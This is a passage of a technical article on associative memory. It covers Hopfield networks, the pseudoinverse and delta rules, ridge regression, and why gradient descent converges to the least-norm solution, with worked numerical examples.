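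Kohonen wanted a memory that could recall one vector, the datum, when given another, the key. The memory is a matrix, and each of its outputs is a linear unit that learns by the Hebb rule. Researchers at the time were comparing biological memory to holograms, which survive the loss of some parts, and Kohonen showed that a correlation matrix has a similar tolerance. In one simulation with 140 inputs, the network had 4,000 randomly connected memory elements instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. It still reconstructed each of two stored images, with some gaps, from a key that resembled that image.

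Recall in Kohonen's associative memory was perfect only for orthogonal keys. In 1973, Kohonen and a colleague removed that restriction by using the pseudoinverse of the matrix of keys. This made recall exact for any linearly independent keys and the best least-squares approximation for dependent ones.

The same correction reappeared in the 1980s in work on Hopfield networks. A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron is set to the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' values. Storing a pattern means choosing weights that make it stable, so that the network stays in that pattern once it reaches it. Ideally, the network also recovers the pattern from a corrupted copy.

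A Hopfield network can tolerate some crosstalk because only the sign of each neuron's input matters. The overlap between two random patterns, divided by $N$, is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, so the crosstalk from all the other patterns adds up to about $\sqrt{P/N}$, compared with a correct signal of 1. Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, put the limit for the Hebb rule at $P \approx 0.138N$. At that load the typical crosstalk is 0.37, enough to flip about 0.4% of the neurons at the first step. Those errors add to the crosstalk that other neurons receive, and at higher loads they spread until the pattern is lost.

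In 1985 Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus showed in *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks* how to calculate weights that, in most cases, make any chosen set of states stable. Treat each neuron as a linear unit whose required response to each pattern is its own value in that pattern. Collecting the least-norm weights of all $N$ neurons into one matrix gives

$$J = X^T C^{-1} X = X^+X,$$

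the matrix that removes the null-space part of a vector and keeps the rest. Each stored pattern lies in the row space, so $J$ leaves it unchanged.

Kanter and Sompolinsky analysed a version of this network in *Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987). They gave each state an energy equal to its squared distance from the row space, so the stored patterns have the lowest possible energy. The network can store any linearly independent patterns, up to $P = N$, which is about seven times the limit for the Hebb rule with random patterns. But in simulations with up to 400 neurons, the largest distance from which the network could still recover a pattern shrank to zero as $P$ approached $N$.

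The formula for $J$ shows why the network loses its ability to correct errors as it stores more patterns. When the input is a stored pattern plus random noise, $J$ preserves the pattern and keeps about $P/N$ of the noise's squared length. With few patterns, this removes most of the noise. With $P = N$ independent patterns, the row space is the whole space and $J$ is the identity matrix. Every state then reproduces itself, so the network can't correct any errors.

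### Different answers to similar patterns

Overlap also determines how long the least-norm weight vector has to be. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has $P$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Its inverse has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$, so

$$\|w_*\|^2 = y^T C^{-1} y = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{(u_i \cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the squared component of the required responses along one eigenvector, divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Responses along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore require weights with a larger norm.

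In the running example, the eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.2. The required responses $(1, 1)$ lie entirely along the first, which gives a squared length of $2/1.8 = 1.11$, as before. Now keep the patterns and change the required responses to $(1, -1)$. The first constraint still fixes $w_1 = 1$, but the second becomes $0.8 + 0.6\,w_2 = -1$. The least-norm solution is

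$$w_* = (1, -3, 0), \qquad \|w_*\|^2 = \frac{2}{0.2} = 10.$$

This is nine times the squared length for $(1, 1)$, even though the patterns are the same in both cases and the required responses are no larger. Giving different responses to similar inputs requires a longer weight vector.

For any two patterns of length 1 with overlap $c$, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. The table gives the smallest squared length of the weight vector for each pair of required responses.

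| Overlap $c$ | Same answer, $(1, 1)$ | Opposite answers, $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 200 |

When two input patterns overlap, the inverse correlation matrix lowers the weight norm needed to give them the same output and raises the norm needed to give them opposite outputs. The same output needs a smaller norm because weights that produce it for one pattern already partly produce it for the other. For opposite outputs, the norm grows without limit as the patterns become nearly identical.

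We can see why without eigenvectors. When the input changes from one pattern to another, a linear unit's response changes by at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between them. The patterns in the example are $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ apart, and the response must change by 2, so the weight vector must be at least $2/\sqrt{0.4} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ long. The least-norm solution achieves this minimum because it points along the difference between the patterns, $(0.2, -0.6, 0)$.

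With more patterns, the eigenvalues generalise this idea of distance. If we add up the patterns using the entries of $u_i$ as coefficients, the result has squared length $\lambda_i$. When $\lambda_i$ is small, the patterns nearly cancel in that combination, and the unit needs large weights to produce the required combination of responses from such a short vector. Biswas and colleagues extended their theory from orthogonal patterns to overlapping ones because they regard overlap as typical of real neural activity.

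### Errors in the required responses

The response directions that require the largest weights are also the ones in which small errors do the most damage. Suppose the true required responses in the running example are $(1, 1)$, but someone measures them as $(1.1, 0.9)$. The least-norm solution changes from $(1, 0.333, 0)$ to $(1.1, 0.033, 0)$, so 10% errors in the responses reduce the second weight by 90%. If both measurements had been 0.1 too high, the solution would have been $(1.1, 0.367, 0)$, with each nonzero weight off by only 10%.

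If the errors are independent and have variance $s^2$, the expected squared length of the resulting error in the weights is

$$s^2 \left( \frac{1}{\lambda_1} + \frac{1}{\lambda_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\lambda_P} \right).$$

In the example, the sum in parentheses is $0.56 + 5$, so the smaller eigenvalue accounts for 90% of it. The weight of $-100$ in the earlier example of nearly dependent patterns arose in the same way, because the required responses had a component along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue was almost zero.

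This can happen even when no two patterns resemble each other. Each diagonal entry of $C^{-1}$ is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of one pattern that no linear combination of the others can reproduce. For the second pattern in the example, that part is $(0, 0.6, 0)$, and the entry is $1/0.36 \approx 2.78$. As the number of patterns grows, they span more of the space, so the part of each pattern that the others cannot reproduce gets shorter.

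Random patterns show how quickly the problem grows. Take $N = 1000$ inputs and draw every entry of every pattern from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/N$, so that patterns have a length of about 1. The average diagonal entry of $C^{-1}$ is then $N/(N - P - 1)$. This is about 1.1 for 100 patterns and 2 for 500, but 10 for 900 and 111 for 990. The smallest eigenvalue of $C$ meanwhile falls from about 0.09 for 500 patterns to about 0.003 for 900. Any two of these patterns are still almost perpendicular, but the small overlaps add up. Beyond $P = N$ the patterns cannot be independent, and $C$ has no inverse. (How much these large weights harm predictions depends on the new inputs as well.)

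### Adding a constant to the diagonal

Ridge regression adds its penalty $\mu$ to every diagonal entry of $C$ before inverting. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue rises from $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_i + \mu$. The inverse therefore multiplies each component by at most $1/\mu$, however small $\lambda_i$ is, but the unit produces only a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \mu)$ of the target output along each eigenvector.

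In the running example with equal required responses, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the unit's responses to about 5% below their targets. When the required responses are opposite, the same penalty reduces them to 67% of their targets, and the squared length of the weight vector falls from 10 to 4.4. The penalty therefore mostly affects the distinctions that require the largest weights. This helps if those distinctions are measurement errors, but not if they are what the unit is meant to learn.

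When $\mu$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $C$, $(C + \mu I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\mu$, so the weights are nearly the Hebb weights divided by $\mu$. The Hebb rule and the least-norm solution are the two ends of one family. Serricchio and colleagues describe rules for Hopfield networks that also lie between the Hebb and pseudoinverse rules. Intermediate rules leave some crosstalk but preserve the network's ability to correct errors.

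Training on noisy copies of the patterns has a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Suppose that independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs every input each time a pattern appears, while the required response stays the same. The noise adds $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the expected squared error on each pattern, so the total becomes

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + P\sigma^2 \|w\|^2.$$

This is ridge regression with $\mu = P\sigma^2$. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 in each input corresponds to $\mu = 0.1$. Noise in the inputs therefore shrinks the weights, while fitting noisy required responses exactly tends to make them larger.

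In a Hopfield-like network whose neurons are on or off, van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove found that noise during training adds a variance term to the diagonal of the $N \times N$ matrix of products between inputs. This term is larger for neurons that the noise disturbs more. The resulting weights differ from the pseudoinverse solution, and the network recovers stored patterns from a greater distance.

Noise also removes the influence of the starting weights. The learning rule never changes the null-space part of those weights without noise, but with noise that part adds to the error, so training gradually reduces it to zero. Less noise makes this slower. In calculations with 128 neurons and 16 patterns, van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove found that the time to reach the final weights grew without limit as the noise approached zero. With no noise, the weights converged in 50 steps, but the result still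 depended on the starting weights.

### Can a synapse learn the inverse?

A learning rule is local if each synapse changes using only information available at that synapse. The Hebb rule is local because the change depends only on the input and the required response. The formula with $C^{-1}$ does not appear to be local, because each coefficient in $C^{-1}y$ depends on the overlaps among all the patterns, and each overlap depends on all the inputs. Storing a new pattern also changes the coefficients of the old ones. In the running example, the first pattern's coefficient is 1 when it is the only pattern stored, and adding the second pattern lowers it to $\tfrac59$.

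Serricchio and colleagues object that the pseudoinverse rule needs a "deus ex machina" that knows the state of the entire network. This is a fair objection to calculating the inverse inside a brain, but a unit can reach the same weights by a different route. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, replaces the required response in the Hebb rule with the unit's error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y_k - w \cdot x^{(k)})\,x^{(k)},$$

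where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A synapse needs its own input and one number, the error, which is the same for every synapse on the unit.

With $\eta = 1$ and zero starting weights, the first pattern in the running example changes the weights to $(1, 0, 0)$. The response to the second pattern is then 0.8, so the rule adds 0.2 times that pattern and gives $(1.16, 0.12, 0)$. This makes the first response slightly wrong, and the next presentation of the first pattern corrects it. Each further pass reduces the remaining error by 36%, and the weights approach $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$. This method avoids computing $C^{-1}$ but requires presenting the patterns repeatedly. For two patterns with an overlap of 0.99, each pass would remove only 2% of the error.

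Johannet, Personnaz and colleagues, in *Specification and Implementation of a Digital Hopfield-Type Associative Memory with On-Chip Training*, measured how overlap slows training when they designed a 64-neuron memory chip. They chose local learning rules because these needed little extra circuitry. In their simulations, the number of training passes hardly depended on the number of neurons when the patterns were uncorrelated. When the patterns had an average overlap of 0.16 relative to their squared length, the number of passes grew almost with the square of the number of neurons. With 9 bits per weight, a 64-neuron network still behaved much like one with the exact pseudoinverse weights, as long as the average overlap stayed below 0.3.

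It is possible to avoid repeated passes by storing more than the weights. Tapson and van Schaik (2012), in *Learning the Pseudoinverse Solution to Network Weights*, use a second matrix, $\theta$, with one row and one column per input. When a pattern $x$ with required response $y$ arrives, they update both:

$$b = \frac{\theta x}{1 + x^T\theta x}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + (y - w \cdot x)\,b, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - (\theta x)\,b^T.$$

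Tapson and van Schaik call $\theta$ the inhibition matrix, because it reduces weight changes along directions that earlier patterns have already used. They tested the method on handwritten digits, with 5,760 neurons between the image and the output. One pass through the training images gave a typical error of 2.75% on new images.

They present the result as identical to the pseudoinverse solution, but the match depends on the starting value of $\theta$. They start with the identity matrix divided by the number of weights, which is algebraically equivalent to ridge regression with a penalty equal to that number. In the running example the penalty is 3, and the weights after both patterns are only $(0.375, 0.125, 0)$. A large enough starting matrix would bring them arbitrarily close to the pseudoinverse solution, $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$. The penalty also matters less as examples accumulate.

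The method is more biologically plausible than it first looks from the formulas. Connections among the inputs could compute $\theta x$, which would then be the inputs' activity after inhibition. Each entry of $\theta$ changes by minus the product of two such activities, divided by a number common to the whole network. This is close to a Hebb rule with the sign reversed. But the brain would still need a connection for every pair of inputs, and a way to compute and broadcast the common divisor. Tapson and van Schaik argue from general principles of brain computation, not from evidence that any circuit does this.

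Designers of language models face the same choice between rules. Linear attention, which some of these models use, stores associations between keys and values in a matrix, and its simplest form is Kohonen's memory. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the delta rule improves on this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. Overlapping keys still interfere under the delta rule. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) proposes an update in which interference depends on the product of key overlap and value overlap, so orthogonal keys or orthogonal values are enough to protect a stored association. *Depth Memory* (2026) uses an exact recursion like Tapson and van Schaik's. Its memory passes from one layer of the network to the next, and since layers run in sequence anyway, updating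 one step at a time loses no parallelism.

Other proposals for Hopfield networks are inspired by sleep. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer let a network settle from random starting states, often into unwanted mixtures of the stored patterns, and then weakened those states with a sign-reversed Hebb rule. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, combined this unlearning with reinforcement of the stored patterns. They proved that their procedure takes the Hebb matrix to the pseudoinverse matrix with high probability, which raises the capacity from about $0.14N$ to $N$. In many earlier versions, too much unlearning also erased the memories. Serricchio and colleagues avoid this by strengthening a stored pattern each time they weaken a settled state. Their rule is local and can run indefinitely. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, it stored random patterns at loads up to $P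 = N$, and it recovered correlated patterns from more distant starting states than uncorrelated ones.

Removing all crosstalk may not be best for a memory. In *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026) study a network that sees several corrupted copies of each of many hidden originals, which they call archetypes. The pseudoinverse rule stores every copy as a separate memory, although it would be more useful to remember the archetype. Benedetti and colleagues replace $C$ with its expected value, which depends only on which copies belong together and how similar such copies are on average. The rule is then local, because each weight depends only on these known averages and the activities of the two neurons it connects. It also keeps the crosstalk caused by chance resemblances in the training set. In simulations with 8,192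 neurons and four copies of each archetype, networks that started at an archetype could settle in states closer to it than to any of the copies.

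## Why does gradient descent end at the least-norm solution?

In the running example, the delta rule approached the least-norm weights even though it makes no reference to their length. Gradient descent on all the patterns at once does the same. Let $r = y - Xw$ be the residual, the list of amounts by which the responses fall short of their targets. The gradient of the squared-error loss $L(w)$ is $-X^T r$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ is

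$$w \leftarrow w + \eta X^T r.$$

The product $X^T r$ is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by its residual. Weights that start at zero are therefore a linear combination of the patterns after every step, so they stay in the row space.

The row space contains only one exact solution, the least-norm one, because all exact solutions have the same row-space part. So if gradient descent from zero reaches an exact fit, it has reached the least-norm solution.

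It remains to show that it does reach an exact fit. Putting the update into the definition of the residual gives

$$r_{\text{new}} = y - X(w + \eta X^T r) = (I - \eta C)\,r.$$

Along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, each step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. For independent patterns every eigenvalue is positive, so the residual shrinks to zero as long as all these factors lie strictly between $-1$ and $1$. That requires

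$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

In the running example $\lambda_{\max} = 1.8$, so any learning rate below 1.11 works. With $\eta = 0.5$ and required responses $(1, 1)$, the weights go from zero to $(0.9, 0.3, 0)$, then to $(0.99, 0.33, 0)$, and converge to $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$.

We can also watch the inverse correlation matrix appear. Each step adds $\eta r$ to the pattern coefficients, so their limit is a geometric series:

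$$a = \eta\left[I + (I - \eta C) + (I - \eta C)^2 + \dots\right]y = C^{-1}y.$$

In the example, each coefficient is $0.5 + 0.05 + 0.005 + \dots = \tfrac59$.

The result changes little when the patterns are linearly dependent. An eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue zero is a combination in which the patterns cancel, so a residual along it doesn't change the weights and never shrinks. Gradient descent from zero then ends at the pseudoinverse solution, which for the three conflicting constraints was $(\tfrac23, \tfrac29, 0)$. The third pattern raises the largest eigenvalue from 1.8 to 5.4, so the learning rate would have to be lower. At $\eta = 0.5$, the weights would grow without limit.

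### Other starting points

If training starts from nonzero weights $w_0$, each step is still a sum of patterns, so the null-space part of $w_0$ never changes. Training therefore ends at the exact solution nearest to $w_0$, which the earlier formula gives with $w_0$ as the reference point.

Suppose training in the running example starts at $(0, 0, 2)$. These weights give a response of zero to both patterns, so the first two weights go through the same values as before, and training ends at $(1, \tfrac13, 2)$. This solution is 1.05 from the starting point, while the least-norm solution is 2.26 from it. Its squared length is 5.11, compared with 1.11 for the least-norm solution, and its response to the new pattern $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ is 2 instead of 0.8.

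In their 1991 textbook on neural computation, Hertz, Krogh and Palmer compare the loss surface to a rain gutter. Gradient descent slides down the side and stops at the bottom, but never moves along the gutter, because the bottom is level. They call the resulting freedom in the weights an "inconsequential uncertainty". It is inconsequential if the unit only has to reproduce its stored associations, but it can change the unit's output for a new pattern outside the row space.

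Large random starting weights can therefore leave the unit far from the least-norm solution. Suppose that a unit has 1,000 inputs and 100 random training patterns of length about 1, and that each starting weight is random with standard deviation 1. The part of the starting weights that training doesn't change adds a random amount to the response to a new random pattern, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the required responses are $\pm1$, this random amount is about as large as the responses themselves. If the starting weights are a hundred times smaller, so is the random amount, and the unit ends up close to the least-norm solution for practical purposes.

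Gradient descent also cannot undo later changes to the weights in the null space. If we add 0.1 to each weight of $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$ and resume training, the weights converge to $(1, \tfrac13, 0.1)$. If we repeat this with random disturbances, the null-space part follows a random walk, and its typical length grows with the square root of the number of disturbances.

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, looked for the same effect in a five-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images. They trained it until it made no errors on the training set, then added noise to all its weights after every 100 further passes through the data. The training loss recovered each time, but the weights grew longer and the loss on new images rose. This is what a linear unit would do, though the network is not linear, and the theory that connects the two cases is informal.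 (Poggio and colleagues describe its rigour as that of a physicist, not a mathematician.)

### Speed

The recursion for the residual shows how fast learning converges as well as where it converges. With $\eta = 0.5$, the two factors in the running example are $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Required responses of $(1, 1)$ lie along the first eigenvector, so their error shrinks tenfold per step. For $(1, -1)$, the error shrinks by only 10% per step and takes 44 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. Learning is slowest along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where $C^{-1}$ also gives the largest weights.

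A higher learning rate helps only up to a point, because the direction with the largest eigenvalue starts to overshoot. The best compromise for the slowest direction is $\eta = 2/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda_{\min})$, which makes the two extreme factors equal in size:

$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

In the example, $\kappa = 9$ and the best learning rate is 1. The factors are then $-0.8$ and $0.8$, and the error for $(1, -1)$ falls to 1% of its initial value in 21 steps. If the two patterns had an overlap of 0.99 instead of 0.8, this would take 459 steps.

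Hertz and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the loss $x^2 + 20y^2$ and four learning rates. At 0.02, gradient descent soon brings $y$ near its optimum but hardly moves $x$. At 0.0505, $y$ swings back and forth by a growing amount. The best rate, about 0.048, still leaves 14% of the starting error after 20 steps.

For the random patterns with 1,000 inputs from the previous section, the slowest direction takes about 80 steps to reach 1% when there are 500 patterns, and about 3,300 when there are 900. Gradient descent reaches the least-norm solution only in the limit, and when $P$ is near $N$, it may take many steps to get close.

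### One pattern at a time

Large models usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch per step. For a single linear unit and one example per step, this is the Widrow-Hoff delta rule, and each update adds a multiple of one pattern to the weights. The row-space argument therefore still applies. The order of the patterns and the learning rate affect how quickly the weights converge, but if they start at zero and converge to an exact fit, it is the least-norm one.

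The Kaczmarz method is the version in which each update divides by the squared length of the pattern:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{y_k - w \cdot x^{(k)}}{\|x^{(k)}\|^2}\,x^{(k)}.$$

In the picture of the room, this moves the weights to the nearest point on one wall, which is the smallest change that makes the unit's response to that pattern exactly right. The first medical scanner used this method to reconstruct images, according to Strohmer and Vershynin in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*. *Faster randomized block Kaczmarz algorithms* (2019) describes one randomised Kaczmarz update as one step of stochastic gradient descent with a particular step size.

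The original method's speed is hard to predict because it depends on the order of the constraints. Strohmer and Vershynin avoid this by choosing each constraint at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of its pattern. They prove that each update then reduces the expected squared distance to the solution by at least a fixed fraction, which in our notation is $\lambda_{\min}$ divided by the sum of the squared pattern lengths. Their proof covers systems with at least as many equations as unknowns. *Rows vs Columns for Linear Systems of Equations* (2014) treats systems with fewer equations than unknowns, where the method, started from zero, converges to $X^T C^{-1}y$ because no update adds a null-space part.

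In the running example, the guaranteed fraction is 10% per update. Strictly alternating between the two patterns achieves 36%. Random choice does worse because it often repeats the pattern that the unit has just fitted, and that update changes nothing. Random order helps when there are many constraints in an unhelpful order. In Strohmer and Vershynin's test, which reconstructed a signal from 700 irregularly spaced samples, random order clearly outperformed going through the samples in sequence.

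*Rows vs Columns for Linear Systems of Equations* also gives a counterexample. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, choosing the value that most reduces the squared error. The errors go to zero, but the steps do not lie along patterns, so the weights need not approach the least-norm solution. In the four-input case from the handbook chapter, starting from zero and adjusting the first weight first gives $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ in one step. This fits exactly, but its squared length is three times that of $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$. The optimiser Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps are also generally not sums of patterns.

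Momentum does not have this problem. It adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + \eta X^T r, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v.$$

If $v$ starts at zero, it is always a sum of past gradients and so a sum of patterns. Momentum changes the path through the row space and usually the speed, but not the end point. With the best settings for the running example, $\eta = 1.25$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the weights still approach $(1, -3, 0)$, but the error for $(1, -1)$ falls below 1% in 10 steps instead of 21.

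### Stopping early

Because gradient descent learns different directions at different speeds, stopping before the fit is exact leaves out mostly the slow ones. Starting from zero, after $k$ steps the unit produces a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^k$$

of the required response along each eigenvector of $C$. Ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ produces the fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \mu)$. Both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. No single penalty makes them equal for every eigenvalue, but $\mu = 1/(\eta k)$ is a good match, so more steps correspond to a weaker penalty.

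The table compares them for the running example with $\eta = 0.5$.

| Steps | Matching penalty | $(1, 1)$: gradient descent | $(1, 1)$: ridge | $(1, -1)$: gradient descent | $(1, -1)$: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 47% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 100% | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| 44 | 0.045 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 81% |

Gradient descent separates the two directions more sharply than ridge regression does. After two steps, its weights have nearly reached the solution along one direction and barely moved along the other, while the ridge regression weights are still well short of the solution along both.

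Stopping early can be useful when the required responses contain errors. In the earlier example, the true responses were $(1, 1)$ and the measured ones were $(1.1, 0.9)$. Training to convergence on the measured responses gives the weights $(1.1, 0.033, 0)$, while the correct weights are $(1, 0.333, 0)$. Stopping after two steps gives $(1.009, 0.273, 0)$, which is much closer. But if the difference between the two measured responses was real, the unit has learned only 19% of it.

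*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) made the comparison with ridge regression precise. In the limit of very small steps, the fraction becomes $1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}$ at time $t = \eta k$. The paper also proves that each point on the path exactly solves a ridge-like problem whose penalty differs between directions, both in this limit and for finite steps with $\eta < 1/\lambda_{\max}$. After two steps in the running example, that penalty is 0.018 along the direction with eigenvalue 1.8 and 0.85 along the one with eigenvalue 0.2.

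Their main result is that the expected squared error in the weights is never more than 1.69 times as large for early-stopped gradient descent as for the matching ridge solution, whatever the inputs and the true weights. To see why, set the ridge penalty to $\mu = 1/t$ and write $x = t\lambda_i$. The error along each eigenvector comes from the part of the true signal that the method has not yet learned and from the noise that it has learned. The unlearned fraction is $e^{-x}$ for gradient descent and $1/(1+x)$ for ridge, and it is never larger for gradient descent. The learned fraction is $1 - e^{-x}$ for gradient descent and $x/(1+x)$ for ridge, and the first is at most 1.2985 times the second. Squaring 1.2985 gives the factor of 1.69.

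In practice, the two methods are closer than that. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, Ali and colleagues found that the ratio never exceeded 1.22 along the path, and that the methods' lowest errors differed by 0.4%.

For predictions on new inputs, their proof also assumed that the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. It shows that gradient descent, stopped at the right time, has an excess risk at most a constant times that of ridge regression, provided the true relationship is linear, the inputs are well behaved and the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. The constant can be larger than 1.69. Ridge regression, even with the best penalty, can do far worse than gradient descent when the true weights lie mostly along high-variance input directions,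 with a gap that grows as a power of the number of examples. Judging from the table, this may be because ridge regression has to shrink the strong directions noticeably to suppress the weak ones.

In the same work, Wu and colleagues construct problems with one informative input direction and a huge number of very weak ones. On these problems, full gradient descent, even if stopped at the best moment, does much worse than a single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a decreasing learning rate. This happens even when the responses contain no noise, so the least-norm exact fit that gradient descent reaches at convergence is a poor choice there too.

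Stopping early and adding a ridge penalty are partly substitutes. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) analyses gradient descent on a loss that includes the penalty. When the penalty was below its best value, stopping early reduced the expected error to roughly what the best penalty achieves at convergence, but it did not help when the penalty was at or above that value.

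### Earlier statements of the result

Deep-learning researchers came to this argument late. *Error estimates of Kaczmarz and randomized Kaczmarz methods* (2022) notes that Tanabe proved the Kaczmarz method converges to the pseudoinverse solution plus the null-space component of the starting point. Researchers on inverse problems, who reconstruct causes from indirect measurements, call gradient descent on the squared error Landweber iteration. Ali and colleagues trace early stopping of this method to Strand's 1974 work, and early stopping of neural networks to 1989. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, cite a 1996 book by Engl and colleagues for the general result that gradient descent finds the exact solution nearest to its starting point.

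Physicists reached this result through Hopfield networks. In 1987 Diederich and Opper proposed two local learning rules that store up to $N$ correlated patterns without errors, and proved that both converge from any starting weights. Tolmachev and Manton (2020) point out in *New Insights on Learning Rules for Hopfield Networks* that the second rule is, up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the same squared error that the pseudoinverse rule minimises. By the row-space argument, this rule reaches the pseudoinverse weights if it starts from zero. From other starting weights, it stores the patterns equally well but ends at different weights.

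Blatt and Vergini (1991), in *Neural networks*, found a local rule that converges quickly to the pseudoinverse matrix $J$, even for dependent patterns. The required number of presentations of each pattern grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. At the rule's fastest setting, five are enough for 1,000 neurons. *Derivation of Hebb's rule* starts from biology and finds the local rule that uses the least energy in each learning step. Repeating the same patterns under that rule leads to a modified pseudoinverse solution, with the inverse of a reduced correlation matrix in place of $C^{-1}$.

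*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* introduced this result to deep learning in 2016, giving the row-space argument for stochastic gradient descent in a few lines of algebra. Its new step was to treat the old result as a possible clue to why overparameterised models generalise, an idea it tested on image data.

### Weight decay and noisy responses

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With decay strength $\mu$, the update is

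$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\mu)\,w + \eta X^T r.$$

With weight decay, training ends at the ridge solution from any start, because the null-space part of the weights is multiplied by $1 - \eta\mu$ at every step. This solution does not fit the constraints exactly. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.01$ and starting weights $(0, 0, 2)$, the third weight halves about every 138 steps, and the weights approach $(0.994, 0.331, 0)$. A little weight decay therefore gives nearly the least-norm solution even after a bad start, if training continues long enough.

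If the required responses contain fixed errors, gradient descent fits those errors exactly. If each presentation of a pattern comes with a fresh error, the residuals don't stay at zero, so the weights never settle at a constant learning rate. For one pattern of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the response keeps fluctuating around the correct value with 58% of the standard deviation of the errors. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to 23%, and gradually lowering the rate to zero can remove the fluctuation. Neither the errors nor the learning rate changes the null-space part of the weights, because every update is still a multiple of a pattern.

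A single-pattern rule also keeps changing the weights when constraints conflict, because satisfying one constraint exactly breaks another. *Randomized Block Kaczmarz Method with Projection for Solving Least Squares* (2014) explains that the randomised Kaczmarz method then approaches the least-squares solution only to within a distance proportional to the largest error in the constraints.

### Classification losses

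Squared error has a minimum that the weights can reach. Classifiers usually train on a loss that has none. For labels $y_k = \pm1$, the logistic loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{P} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_k\, w \cdot x^{(k)}}\right).$$

The loss is positive for all weights. If some weight vector gives every pattern the correct sign, each doubling of that vector lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weight vector grow without limit, and only its direction can converge.

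Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest distance from any training pattern to the boundary where the unit's output changes sign. Once the weights are long, a pattern's influence on the gradient falls off exponentially with $y_k\, w \cdot x^{(k)}$, so nearly all of each step comes from the patterns closest to the boundary. Those steps raise the smallest values of $y_k\, w \cdot x^{(k)}$, which favours the direction that keeps the closest patterns as far from the boundary as possible.

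This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, as Poggio and colleagues stress. The null-space part still never changes, because the steps are still sums of patterns, but it becomes negligible beside a row-space part that grows without bound. However, the length of the weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the running example, with both labels $+1$, the start $(0, 0, 2)$ and a learning rate of 0.5, the row-space part takes about 200 million steps to become ten times as large as the third weight. Becoming a hundred times as large would take more than $10^{82}$ steps, so the start still matters in any real training run.

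Stopping training early with this loss also has a similar effect to adding an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights. Wu and colleagues cite a result for every smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss. If each stopping time is matched with a suitable penalty strength, the two methods give weights that point within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. According to *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025), theory for logistic regression has more often dealt with the limit of endless training than with early stopping.

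The maximum-margin direction is sometimes the same as that of the least-norm fit to the labels. To find it, one can look for the shortest weight vector with

$$y_k\, w \cdot x^{(k)} \ge 1 \quad \text{for every pattern},$$

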